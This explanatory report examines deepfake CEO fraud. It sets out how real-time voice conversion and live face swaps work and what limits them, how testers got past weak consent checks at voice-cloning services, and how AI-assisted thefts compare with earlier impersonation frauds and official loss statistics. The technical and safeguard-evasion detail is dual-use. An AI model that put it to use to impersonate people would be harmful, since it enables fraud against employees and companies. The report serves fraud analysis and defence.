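There are two main ways to clone a voice, which means making synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. In text-to-speech cloning, someone types a sentence and the software reads it aloud in the imitated person's voice. In voice conversion, someone speaks and the software changes their voice into the imitated person's as they talk. A live face swap does something similar with video, replacing the caller's face with someone else's but keeping the caller's movements.

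### Speech from typed text

Text-to-speech cloning drew wide attention in January 2023, when Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a system that could imitate a voice from a three-second sample. Several companies now sell similar software as a web service. The customer uploads a recording, types some text and gets an audio file.

On a live call, the main drawback of typed speech is the delay. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs 30 seconds to type a 20-word answer that takes about eight seconds to say. A fraudster can prepare clips in advance, but only for questions they expect. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Warn AI Can Clone Voices Within Minutes* (2025), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency response team, both typed speech and prepared clips work less well in conversation because responses are slow and realism is limited.

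The group in the New York case could still have used this method, since a few prepared sentences might have been enough for the chief executive's short part. Some AI systems can also compose and speak their own replies without anyone typing, but no published account of the case mentions one.

### Changing one voice into another

Voice conversion works better for unexpected questions because the fraudster answers them aloud. The software has to keep the caller's words while replacing the voice. *Conan* (Zhang, Tian and Duan, 2025) divides this work among three components. One extracts the content of the speech, another extracts the style of the voice to imitate, and the third generates the new sound.

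*MeanVC* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first cuts the caller's speech into chunks of 160 milliseconds, roughly the length of a short syllable. A speech-recognition network then turns each chunk into numbers that describe its sounds. Such networks learn to recognise the same word from many speakers, so the numbers carry more information about the word than about the voice.

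A separate network turns a recording of the target, the person whose voice the caller wants, into another list of numbers, called a speaker embedding. Two recordings of one person should produce similar lists, and recordings of two people should produce different ones. Researchers usually compare two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

a · b means multiplying each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adding the results. Dividing by the lengths, |a| and |b|, keeps the score between −1 and 1. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers, but if each voice had only two, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96.

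A third network combines the caller's sounds with the target's voice to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. The network also uses the previous few chunks, which keeps the voice consistent from one syllable to the next. A final program, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into audio.

The hardest part is separating the words from the voice. If traces of the caller's voice remain in the first set of numbers, the result sounds like a mixture of two people, but if the software removes too much, the speech loses its natural intonation. In *Zero-VC*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) disguised the voices in their training recordings so that the converter could not learn to copy the original speaker. The disguised recordings scored 0.119 for similarity to that speaker, compared with 0.704 for recordings altered by an older method. The finished converter's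 output scored 0.521 for similarity to the target voice and 0.171 to the voice of the person speaking.

### Why delay matters

In conversation, people typically leave about a fifth of a second between turns. When the gap grows, they start to interrupt each other or wonder why the other person is hesitating. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms standards, advises that a one-way delay below 150 ms doesn't affect most calls, and that networks should generally keep the delay under 400 ms.

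A live converter adds delay because it has to wait for some speech to arrive and then process it. Ma and colleagues measured both parts on a single processor core:

160 ms of waiting + 51.52 ms of computing = 211.52 ms

The software processed each chunk in about a third of the time the chunk lasted, so it was ready before the next one arrived. If processing took longer than the chunk lasted, the converter would fall further behind with every sentence. Two earlier systems had this problem on the same processor core, taking about 2.0 and 2.4 seconds per chunk, although they would run faster on better hardware.

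Other recent systems are quicker. Guo, Ning and colleagues (2025) reported a total delay of 77.1 ms in *SynthVC*. Li and colleagues reduced the built-in wait to 20 ms, compared with 40 to 60 ms for three earlier systems, but their figure excludes computing time, so it cannot be compared with the other two.

The phone or internet connection adds its own delay. If that delay were 100 ms, the total for Ma and colleagues' system would be a little over 300 ms, within the 400 ms limit. A lag that long is noticeable, but ordinary international calls can have one too.

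These papers all appeared in 2025 or 2026, but the alleged scheme began in July 2024, so the group may have started with slower or less convincing software. Live voice conversion was already possible by then. Google researchers had presented StreamVC, one of the three earlier systems in Li and colleagues' comparison, in January 2024.

### Where converted voices go wrong

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *X-VC* that it is difficult to achieve both a close resemblance and a short delay. Ma and colleagues tested this trade-off by varying the length of the chunks, running the converted Mandarin speech through a speech-recognition program and counting the characters it got wrong. The error rate was 4.4% with 200 ms chunks and 5.0% with 160 ms chunks, but 10.0% with 80 ms chunks, which contain too little speech for the software to interpret reliably.

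Background noise caused more errors. In a separate test with four target voices, the error rate rose from 3.3% for clean recordings to 12.8% for noisy ones. The program got only 2.9% of characters wrong in the noisy originals, so most of the extra mistakes came from the conversion.

Even a clean conversion leaves parts of the caller's speech unchanged. These systems mainly replace timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different when they say the same word at the same pitch. The caller's timing and intonation largely carry over, and some of their accent probably does too. Zhang and colleagues' system is designed to copy more of the target's style, but the caller still chooses the words, so an impersonated chief executive might use a word the real one never does, such as "kindly".

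Ma and colleagues found faults in the high frequencies of their generated speech and added a training stage to reduce them. A traditional phone line would remove many of these faults anyway, because it carries little sound above 3,400 hertz.

### Swapping a face on live video

A face swap starts with the caller's webcam picture and at least one photograph of the target. For each frame, the software finds the caller's face and marks the area to replace. It then generates the target's face with the caller's expression, gaze and head position, under the same lighting, and blends it into the picture. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, use a weight, w, for the blending:

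result = w × generated face + (1 − w) × original picture

The weight is 1 in the middle of the face and falls gradually to 0 outside it, to avoid a visible seam.

Generating the right face is hard because most of the picture should stay the same. Luo and colleagues found that a standard training method barely penalised a model for producing the wrong person, as long as the expression, pose and lighting were right. They added a face-recognition network to training to score the resemblance. Without it, the similarity score fell from 0.573 to 0.241.

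They also compared their method with six others on the same high-end consumer graphics card. Three of the results show how much the methods differ:

| Method | Frames per second | Delay | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest method, one frame at a time | 28.6 | 0.05 seconds | 0.735 |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 21.2 | 1.78 seconds | 0.577 |
| Large video model, whole frames | 1.8 | 44.9 seconds | 0.734 |

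A method can generate enough frames per second for smooth video and still have a long delay. Luo and colleagues' method produces a fairly smooth picture, but it generates frames in groups, so each one appears almost two seconds late. On a call, the caller's voice would have to be delayed by the same amount to match the lips. The fastest method has almost no delay and the highest score, but it processes each frame separately, which can cause flicker. Despite its score, Luo and colleagues thought its faces looked less realistic than those from their own method.

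The remaining weaknesses appear mostly when the caller moves. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) list flicker, errors at the edge of the swapped area, a face that looks less like the target at extreme angles, and trouble when something covers part of the face. They tested two freely available programs with six volunteers, who turned their heads, changed expression or covered part of their faces on request. One program could keep a hand visible in front of the swapped face, so the older advice to ask a caller to put a hand in front of their face may not work against every fake.

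The volunteers also took a median of one second longer to complete the requested movements when they used a face swap. The extra time included the software's processing and any hesitation by the volunteers. The test covered only six people and two programs, so the result may not hold for other software or faster computers.

A face swap leaves the caller's hair, build, hands and surroundings largely unchanged. Firc and colleagues matched the volunteers with targets of the same gender and ethnic group because mismatches often make the swap unconvincing. Their results therefore apply to conditions that are fairly favourable for an impostor.

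### A live fake or a recording?

A fraudster can also make a fake video in advance and play it during a meeting. The 45-second delay in the table would not matter then, because the software can run for hours before the call. A recording can therefore look better than a live swap, and the fraudster can discard any take with an obvious fault.

In a live swap, the false face moves with the caller, who can respond to an unexpected question or request, which a recording can't do. However, Hong Kong police believed fraudsters used prepared video in the best-known case, a 2024 meeting after which an employee sent about $25 million.

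The prosecutors' wording in the New York case, "voice and/or image", could describe either method. If the supposed chief executive sensibly answered an employee's question, that would suggest live conversion or a human mimic, but none of the published accounts describes such an exchange.

### Why chief executives are easy to copy

Listed companies usually present results to investors every quarter and often post the recordings online. A chief executive who speaks for 15 minutes on each of four results calls leaves an hour of audio a year. Interviews and conference talks add more, often with video of the executive's face from several angles.

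Current systems need far less than an hour of recorded speech. Speechify, a voice-cloning company, asks for a recording of 5 to 60 seconds, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) to US regulators. In *Voice Impersonation and DeepFake Vishing in Realtime*, Lasa, Alobera and López (2025) reported that a realistic clone needs as little as five minutes of recording. An hour of results calls would provide 12 times that amount. The three work for NCC Group, a cybersecurity company that simulates phone fraud to test its clients' defences. Their figure isn't directly comparable with Speechify's, because a service may accept a sample that is too short to produce a clone that would convince a colleague.

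More audio of the target can improve the imitation, but perhaps not by much. When Ma and colleagues gave their system extra training on its four target voices, the similarity score rose from 0.681 to 0.696 on clean recordings and by slightly more on noisy ones. A chief executive with only a few interviews online might therefore be almost as easy to imitate as a famous one.

The recordings can be in a different language from the call. Zheng and colleagues reported strong similarity to the target's voice when the target's sample and the caller's speech were in different languages. An interview in German could therefore help someone imitate the executive in English.

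A single public photograph can be enough to imitate a face, according to Firc and colleagues, and many companies publish portraits of their senior staff. Palmer (2026) wrote in *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks* that the fakes in the alleged scheme drew on media interviews and other public appearances. That is plausible, but Palmer gave no source.

### What voice-cloning companies do to prevent misuse

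A voice-cloning company can check whose voice a customer uploads, limit what the cloned voice says and keep records for the police. In 2024, Proof News examined eight services for *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* and found that most made little or no effort to check for consent.

The US consumer group Consumer Reports ran a similar test of six products in March 2025. Its summary, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four of them, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, lacked basic safeguards against unauthorised cloning. These four only required customers to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to use the voice. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked new customers only for a name and an email address.

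NBC Miami counted five products with weak safeguards because it included Resemble AI. That company required customers to record the voice live, but the testers easily got around this. Only Descript had a somewhat effective check. It asked for a recording of the speaker reading a specific consent statement.

There is little public evidence of much improvement since then. Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'* reported that ElevenLabs had partnered with Reality Defender, which detects deepfakes. The partnership might help someone identify a cloned voice later, but it doesn't establish that the speaker agreed to the cloning.

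In April 2026, Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator, wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and the video company VEED to ask about consent checks, banned customers and hidden marks that identify AI audio. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) published the letters. In Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), an ElevenLabs spokesperson said the company blocks clones of celebrities and public figures and uses automated and human reviews to find violations. The other three companies did not immediately reply to Axios.

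A list of blocked voices is unlikely to cover most targets of CEO fraud. ElevenLabs can recognise a president or a film star, but its list would have to be very long to include the head of every hospital system and pet food company. If a consent check works, it protects everyone equally.

By July 2026, Speechify was asking customers to read a script as well as tick a box, according to the Consumer Federation of America. But the group's testers reported that neither step confirmed the speaker's consent. They also got cloned and ready-made voices to read several known scam messages, including one from a supposed boss who was too busy to talk and needed gift cards. These findings come from a campaign group's draft complaint, and no regulator has ruled on it.

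Consumer Reports also wants companies to block phrases that are common in scams, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. This could catch a fake call from the tax office or a message about gift cards. It would be less useful against the alleged New York scheme, because a real chief executive might say "We need to loop you into a deal," and a filter that blocked this would also block a lot of ordinary business speech.

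### Software that no company controls

All these measures depend on the fraudster using a company's service. Anyone who downloads a model can run it on their own computer, where the company can't ban their account or check for suspicious recordings. If the program adds a hidden mark to its audio, someone who can edit the code may be able to remove it.

Ma and colleagues have published the code for their converter, which is small enough to run on one processor core. Hassan's letters quote NCC Group researchers, who concluded that live voice cloning is "accessible to those with even limited technical and financial means". Li and colleagues complained that most of the highly optimised live converters were closed-source, which made fair comparisons difficult. But a public converter may still be good enough for a fraudster to use on a short phone call.

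Company safeguards can still stop people who would not bother to install software themselves. They also help investigators, because a commercial service may have a customer's payment details, uploaded recordings and login history. An organised group that expects to steal millions has more reason to avoid leaving such records, and can pay someone to run the software privately.

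## Could the same money have been stolen without AI?

Prosecutors allege that the group used AI, but that does not show how much of the $129 million depended on it. Without AI, the employees might have refused to pay. AI may instead have made a trick that already worked on some people succeed more often. Or the same employees might have paid anyway.

The amount a group steals is the product of three numbers:

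money stolen = companies approached × share that pay × average payment

If AI changed only the share that pay, its contribution would be:

part due to AI = 1 − (share that pay without AI ÷ share that pay with AI)

If nobody would have paid without AI, the result is 1, or all $129 million. If AI made no difference, the result is 0. If AI doubled the share who paid, for example from 1% to 2%, the result is a half, or $64.5 million. AI could also have changed the other two numbers by letting a few people approach more companies or ask for larger payments.

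### Groundbreaking technology or something older?

The US Department of Justice mentioned the technology in the title and first sentence of its press release. US Attorney McDonald called it "groundbreaking" in a statement that Information Age quoted. James Barnacle, head of the FBI's New York office, said the alleged scheme showed how criminals could use advanced technology for "large-scale fraud". Neither official claimed that the thefts would have been impossible without AI.

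Brinsa disagreed with the emphasis, writing that the scheme "runs on something much older". Brinsa accepted that the voice cloning worked, if prosecutors are right, but argued that it was convincing mostly because of the material around it: the email from a signature service, the nondisclosure agreement, the real lawyers' names and the handwritten script.

That argument shows that the older methods mattered, but the cloned voice may have been necessary too. An employee might have needed both a believable deal and a familiar voice before sending millions of dollars, in which case the theft would have failed if either had been missing.

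Palmer took a position between the two, describing the fraud as an evolution of business email compromise that deepfakes have "super-charged". Palmer also pointed out that employees find it hard to refuse the boss. That was true before deepfakes, but the pressure works only if the employee believes the boss is calling, and a cloned voice could help convince them.

### Frauds with and without AI

The table lists 11 frauds in which someone impersonated a trusted person or company to obtain a large payment. The dollar figures use approximate exchange rates from when each case became public.

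| Case | Channel | Loss | Recovered or blocked | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Facebook, 2013–15 | Emails and false supplier invoices | $122 million | Most of it | None |
| False Jean-Yves Le Drian, 2015–17 | Phone, and video calls with a silicone mask | About €55 million ($60 million) | Part | None |
| FACC, Austria, 2016 | Email | €52.8 million ($57 million) | €10.9 million | None |
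| Crelan, Belgium, 2016 | Reportedly email | More than €70 million ($76 million) | None reported | None |
| Pathé, Netherlands, 2018 | Email | €19.2 million ($22 million) | None reported | None |
| Tecnimont, India, 2018 | Email and conference calls | $18.6 million | None reported | None |
| UK energy company, 2019 | Phone | €220,000 ($243,000) | None reported | Its insurer's account |
| Arup, Hong Kong, 2024 | Video meeting and messages | HK$200 million ($25.6 million) | None reported | Police and the company |
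| Multinational company, Singapore, 2025 | WhatsApp and video meeting | $499,000 | All | Police |
| False Guido Crosetto, Italy, 2025 | Phone | Nearly €1 million ($1 million) | Nearly all | Judicial sources |
| Fideuram, Italy, 2026 | WhatsApp, phone and email | €95 million ($108 million) | About €56 million | Unnamed sources and press reports |

### Large thefts before voice cloning

The thieves in the Google and Facebook fraud stole nearly as much as is alleged in the New York case, without imitating anyone's voice. Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, registered a company in Latvia with the same name as Quanta, a Taiwanese manufacturer that supplied both firms. He and his accomplices then sent the firms emails and invoices for goods and services that the real Quanta had provided. Google paid about $23 million and Facebook about $99 million. Rimasauskas pleaded guilty in 2019 in the Manhattan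 federal court where the deepfake case is now pending, and a judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

His fraud was business email compromise but not CEO fraud, because the money went out through routine supplier payments and nobody posed as an executive giving a secret order. The case is therefore better evidence of how much a company can lose than of what persuades an employee to obey a caller.

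FACC, which makes aircraft parts, and Crelan, a bank, are closer comparisons. An employee at FACC paid for a fictitious acquisition after receiving emails in the chief executive's name. FACC first put the loss at about €50 million, then said €52.8 million had been sent. Banks blocked €10.9 million of that, leaving a loss of €41.9 million, so press reports give different amounts. Crelan discovered the fraud against it during an internal audit and published few details. Its loss is often given as 75.8 million, which is the amount in dollars, not euros.

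At Pathé, a French cinema chain, the fraudsters emailed the head of the Dutch business, posing as the parent company's chief executive, and asked for money for a confidential acquisition in Dubai. The Dutch managing director and finance director discussed how strange the request was, but the emails alone persuaded them to pay.

The fraud on Tecnimont, an Italian engineering group, most resembles the New York allegations. In November 2018 the head of its Indian business received emails that seemed to come from the group's chief executive, then joined conference calls about a secret acquisition in China. People on the calls posed as the chief executive, a lawyer based in Switzerland and other senior figures. The manager sent $18.6 million to Hong Kong in three payments over a week. Indian press reports of the case did not mention AI, so the fraudsters apparently persuaded the manager with human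 voices.

Fraudsters could also fake a face without AI, as they did when they impersonated Le Drian, France's defence minister and later its foreign minister. For about two years, callers using his name asked wealthy people and foreign leaders to help pay ransoms for French hostages. On some video calls, an impostor wore a silicone mask and sat in a dimly lit copy of a minister's office. Early press reports estimated the loss at up to €80 million, but the usual figure from the 2020 trial is about €55 million. A Paris court convicted Gilbert Chikli of leading the fraud. French courts had already convicted him over phone scams in 2005 and 2006 in which he posed as company bosses.

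A mask imitates only one person, though, and someone has to make it. Voice-cloning software can imitate someone else if given a recording of them, so AI may have done more to increase the number of credible attempts than to make any one of them succeed.

### The video meeting at Arup

Arup is a British engineering and design firm with more than 18,000 employees, according to Fortune (2024). In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in the UK. The message concerned a secret transaction, the South China Morning Post reported. Insurance Business' *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million* reports that the employee feared it was phishing.

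The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video meeting with the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Kong wrote in the South China Morning Post that everyone else on the call was a fake version of a real person. The fraudsters had made the fakes from publicly available video and other footage.

The Hong Kong government described the meeting as pre-recorded, and China Daily (2024) reported that there was no real interaction between the employee and the people on screen. The supposed finance chief spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions and ended it in a hurry, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. The employee then received more payment instructions by instant message.

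Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers, averaging HK$13.3 million ($1.7 million) each, to five Hong Kong bank accounts. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that the employee discovered the fraud after contacting headquarters, and that police received a report on 29 January. The money had gone by then. Police did not name the company, but Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used "fake voices and images".

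Sadler's article for Information Age mentions a theft of about $40 million from a multinational company, which is almost certainly the Arup case with the loss given in Australian dollars. The article lists it as an example of fraud against Australian people and businesses, although the money was stolen from the Hong Kong office of a British firm.

The Arup case is the best public evidence that a deepfake changed someone's mind. The employee distrusted the message at first, but paid after seeing the video meeting. Once the employee believed in the deal, text messages were enough to keep the payments going. It is impossible to know whether a phone call from a good human impostor would have worked as well as the video, as one apparently did at Tecnimont.

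It is not entirely clear how the fraudsters used video. The Standard reported that they also held one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff and told other employees to attend the meeting. If any of those calls were live, only the group meeting lacked interaction.

Hong Kong police recorded few such cases at the time. The Hong Kong government later told a legislator that three deepfake frauds had been reported between January and November 2024. In another of the three, according to China Daily, an employee of a different multinational lost HK$4 million, about $500,000, after a similar fake meeting in May.

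### The cloned lawyer at Fideuram

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank, and manages about €450 billion. In February 2026 its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message in the name of Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The sender asked for urgent transfers for a deal abroad. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) reports that the sender also said technical problems prevented Intesa from making the payments itself.

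The message came from an unfamiliar number. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), a secondhand account of a Milan court's seizure decree, reports that the familiar tone and references still persuaded Molesini.

Molesini then took a call from someone claiming to be the managing partner of the Italian branch of A&O Shearman, a large international law firm. He knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised the voice. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), the fraudsters had cloned the voice with AI, and the real lawyer knew nothing about it. The account details came in emails that seemed to be from the firm. Williams also described a confidentiality agreement, a forged power of attorney and 11 payment instructions on the firm's headed paper.

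The group separately sent Fideuram's head of finance a WhatsApp message in the name of his own chief executive, telling him to expect a request from Molesini for urgent and confidential transfers. Molesini's request then matched the message, so each made the other more believable, and both men were acting in good faith.

The payments began on 23 February, the day of the first message, with €4.98 million to a Portuguese company. Six more transfers to Portuguese companies followed the next day. If Williams' other figures are right, those six must have totalled about €47.6 million. On 25 February Fideuram sent €42.565 million to a company's account in Hong Kong. That day Banco BPI, a Portuguese bank, warned Fideuram about the transactions. Il Giornale instead credited Fideuram's internal checks with raising the alarm.

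All the money sent to Hong Kong came back, but only €13.1 million of the €52.6 million sent to Portugal was still there to block. The result, from the figures Williams gave, is:

€95.18 million − €42.565 million − €13.1 million ≈ €39.5 million missing

Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) gave rounder figures of €95 million stolen, about €53 million recovered and €36 million missing, which leaves €6 million unexplained. The missing money passed through several accounts and was converted into cryptocurrency. Milan prosecutors are investigating one foreign national. According to Williams, the decree connects that person with as little as $4,260 of the missing money. Molesini, who resigned in March citing personal reasons, is not under investigation.

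The evidence that AI was used is weaker than in the Arup case. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, while Il Post and il Giornale retold an investigation by the newspaper Corriere della Sera. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment, and nobody has published a recording or a technical analysis of the call. Williams describes an impostor using a real lawyer's name but doesn't say that the impostor's voice was cloned.

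If the reports are right, the fraudsters used AI to imitate a voice that Molesini knew and would hear, and imitated Messina only in writing. A stranger would have struggled to pass as a personal acquaintance on the phone, so the fraud may well have failed without the cloned voice. Still, Molesini had already accepted a message from an unknown number, and the head of finance apparently heard no fake voice.

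The method in the Fideuram case closely resembles the one alleged in New York, with a chief executive, a real lawyer from a major firm, a secret deal and cryptocurrency. No prosecutor has publicly linked the cases. The full Fideuram sum, about $108 million, is more than the $97 million that New York prosecutors have not itemised, so their total could include at most part of it.

### Smaller losses that made news because of AI

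The UK energy company's insurer, Euler Hermes, told the Wall Street Journal about the case in August 2019 without naming the company. The head of the company thought he was speaking to the chief executive of its German parent and recognised his slight accent and the melody of his voice. He sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. The fraudsters called again to ask for more money, but he had become suspicious, partly because a call came from an Austrian number. The insurer believed the fraudsters had used AI, but it published no recording, and the caller could have been a good human mimic.

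In March 2025, a finance director in Singapore received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the company's chief financial officer. The director then joined a video meeting with what police described as deepfakes of the chief executive and others, and sent $499,000. A request for another $1.4 million raised suspicion. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered all of the first payment.

The Crosetto case repeated the Le Drian fraud with different technology. In February 2025, callers posing as Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, and his staff asked wealthy Italians to help free kidnapped journalists. ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025) cited judicial sources in Milan who said the voice was AI-generated. LaPresse (2025) called it "falsified", which could also describe a human imitation. Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman and former president of Inter Milan football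 club, sent almost €1 million in two transfers, and investigators found the money in a Dutch account.

Both groups impersonated a defence minister, invented a hostage crisis and approached rich people. The group that impersonated Le Drian with a silicone mask took about 55 times as much as the group that impersonated Crosetto. The main reason may have been that the Le Drian group operated for two years, whereas Crosetto publicised the fake calls within days.

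### What the comparison can show

The older cases show that a theft on this scale doesn't require AI. Fraudsters had already used emails to take more than $50 million from a single company, and Tecnimont's manager paid after calls with a fake chief executive and a fake lawyer. Il Giornale called the cloned voice a leap in quality compared with earlier Italian frauds, but it also listed the €18 million Tecnimont loss among the precedents.

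AI could still have been necessary in individual cases. The Arup employee might never have trusted the message without the meeting, even though employees elsewhere trusted similar messages. Some of the companies in the New York case may have lost money only because of a cloned voice, even if others would have lost it anyway.

The size of a loss is a poor guide to the quality of the fake, because it depends heavily on how much the target can authorise and how many payments go through before someone notices. Arup lost $25.6 million because an employee made 15 transfers.

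Comparing totals would also be misleading. The six older frauds in the table took about $356 million and the five with reported AI use took about $135 million, but people remember the older ones because they were large. Three of the five AI cases involved about $1 million or less and would probably have attracted little international attention without the deepfakes.

The main missing figure is the success rate. In every case in the table, somebody paid. Companies seldom announce failed attempts, and many employees delete a suspicious message or hang up without reporting it. A bank in New York stopped one transfer, but that attempt is known only because it appeared in an indictment.

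For example, suppose fraudsters made 100,000 attempts by email alone, of which 100 led to a payment, and 500 attempts with deepfake calls, of which 10 did. Counting only the payments would make email look ten times as dangerous, even though each deepfake attempt was 20 times as likely to work (2% versus 0.1%).

The few figures available for real attempts are too rough to fill the gap. The false Le Drian reportedly approached more than 150 people, and only a handful paid, which suggests a success rate of a few per cent. If the New York group targeted 2,000 companies and about two dozen paid, its rate was about 1.2%. Comparing these rates can't show whether the mask worked better, because the 2,000 and the two dozen are both guesses, and "targeted" might include companies that received one email and ignored it.

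It can also be unclear whether a fraud used AI. A victim who hears a convincing voice on the phone usually cannot tell afterwards whether software produced it. Some reported voice clones may have been human mimics, and some frauds since about 2023 that seemed to use older methods may have involved cloned voices that nobody identified.

Based on the public evidence, AI most likely raised the thieves' success rate. The Arup and Fideuram cases both suggest that a familiar voice or face can overcome doubt. But there is no sound basis for estimating how much AI helped, and the alleged New York scheme may have included thefts that didn't involve AI.

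### What evidence would decide it

Records from seized phones and computers could show which employees in the New York case heard a cloned voice and which received only emails and a call from a supposed lawyer. If only employees who heard the clone paid, that would support the view that AI made the fraud possible. If employees paid equally often with and without hearing it, that would suggest AI was incidental, but only if the two sets of employees were otherwise similar. If the group saved cloned voices for suspicious employees, those employees might have paid less often than trusting ones even though the clones helped.

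Messages between members of the group could also help show whether voice cloning made a difference. If they kept paying for better cloning software after months of results, they presumably thought it earned them money. Complaints that the calls were unnecessary, or that the voice kept giving them away, would suggest that it didn't help.

Employees could say when they became convinced, as the Arup employee apparently did. Their testimony would be most useful if messages sent at the time supported it. After a large loss, employees can easily overestimate how convincing the fake was, and those who risk blame have a reason to.

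A controlled test would give a clearer answer about cloned voices in general. With an employer's permission, security testers could make the same payment request to two randomly chosen groups of staff, using a clone of the boss's voice for one and an unfamiliar human voice for the other. Any difference in the share who agreed would be due to the voice or to chance.

Such a test might have to be large. Testers would need about 2,300 employees in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual statistical threshold. If the rates were 10% and 20%, about 200 in each group would be enough. Few companies have thousands of people who can approve large payments, so several would probably have to combine their results.

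## How much do companies lose to deepfake fraud, and how reliable are the figures?

Nobody has a reliable total for what companies lose to deepfake fraud. The closest official figure is $30.3 million, which is what victims of business email compromise reported losing in 2025 in complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI. That is less than a quarter of the sum alleged in the New York case alone. Forecasts reach tens of billions of dollars, mainly because they include far more than deepfake fraud.

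### The FBI's count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion. Losses were $2.77 billion in 2024 and $2.95 billion in 2023.

Some of that money came from individuals rather than companies. The category includes home buyers who send a deposit to a fraudster posing as their lawyer, and four of the 2025 complaints came from people aged 17 or younger. It also covers fraud by phone or in online meetings, so a theft using a deepfake call counts even if nobody hacked an email account.

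The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its 2025 report, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. It recorded 22,364 of them across all types of crime, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams. Only 135 of the complaints involved business email compromise, with losses of $30.3 million. These made up about 0.5% of all business email compromise complaints and 1% of the losses from that crime.

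The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it mentions artificial intelligence. PPC Land, a marketing news site, concluded that this almost certainly leads to an undercount, because it leaves out victims who don't mention AI. The FBI similarly wrote that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved.

The label could also include frauds that didn't use AI. A victim might wrongly suspect that a voice was synthetic, or might have put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme run entirely by people. The label also doesn't separate deepfakes from other uses of AI. The FBI's description of AI in business email compromise starts with chatbots that write emails in a chief executive's name, so some of the $30.3 million may have been lost to AI-written emails rather than deepfakes.

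The average loss in the 135 complaints was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise as a whole. Fraudsters may steal more when they use AI, or may save it for richer targets. Companies may also investigate large losses more thoroughly and so be more likely to discover AI was involved. With so few complaints, a handful of large thefts could explain the difference.

### British and Australian figures

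British banks count CEO fraud separately, so their figures more closely match the crime alleged in New York. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) uses data from banks and other payment firms, not complaints from victims. These firms confirmed 197 cases of CEO fraud in 2025, with losses of £5.6 million, down from 277 cases and £11.9 million in 2024. Business accounts lost £4.8 million of the 2025 total. Their losses to all scams in which the victim authorised the payment were £75.6 million, 11% less than in 2024.

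The press release UK Finance (2026) issued with the figures includes a statement that criminals are using AI to "industrialise operations". The published data can't confirm or refute this because UK Finance's tables have no category for AI.

In Australia, the closest category is payment redirection, another name for business email compromise. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) puts these losses at A$166.8 million in 2025, up 9.3%. The centre, a government body, did not divide this total between companies and individuals. Small businesses that used its reporting service, Scamwatch, reported losing A$9.5 million, about two-thirds of it to investment scams.

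The centre's breakdown of losses has no AI category either. The centre suggested that AI could be one reason Scamwatch received fewer reports in 2025, because people may find sophisticated scams harder to recognise.

The table converts the totals at about $1.33 to the pound and US$0.69 to the Australian dollar. These rates come from PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* (2026) and Bernama's *Australian Scam Losses Rise 7.8 Pct in 2025* (2026).

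| Source | Closest category | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Companies only? | Records AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | +10% | No | If the complaint mentions it |
| UK Finance | CEO fraud | £5.6 million ($7.4 million) | −53% | No, but business accounts lost £4.8 million | No |
| National Anti-Scam Centre | Payment redirection | A$166.8 million ($115 million) | +9% | No | No |

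The British figure is low partly because UK Finance counts fake invoices separately. Adding those brings the total to £46.9 million (about $62 million), still only about 2% of the American figure. The United States has about five times as many people, so population explains only a small part of the gap. Some of the rest may reflect real differences in fraud, but the FBI also accepts complaints from anyone, including people abroad, whereas UK Finance counts only cases its members have confirmed.

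### Why a deepfake total is hard to obtain

Most fraud statistics classify crimes by the story the victim was told, not by whether a deepfake was used. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so a theft that began with a fake email and ended with a cloned voice could count as business email compromise or as phishing. If a fake chief executive sends a false supplier invoice, a British bank might record the fraud under either of two categories.

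The count also depends on the victim. A company has to report the theft, which it may avoid for fear of embarrassment or lawsuits, and someone there has to realise that the voice or face was fake. A rough estimate of the true losses would be:

true losses = recorded losses × share that involved deepfakes ÷ (share reported × share recognised)

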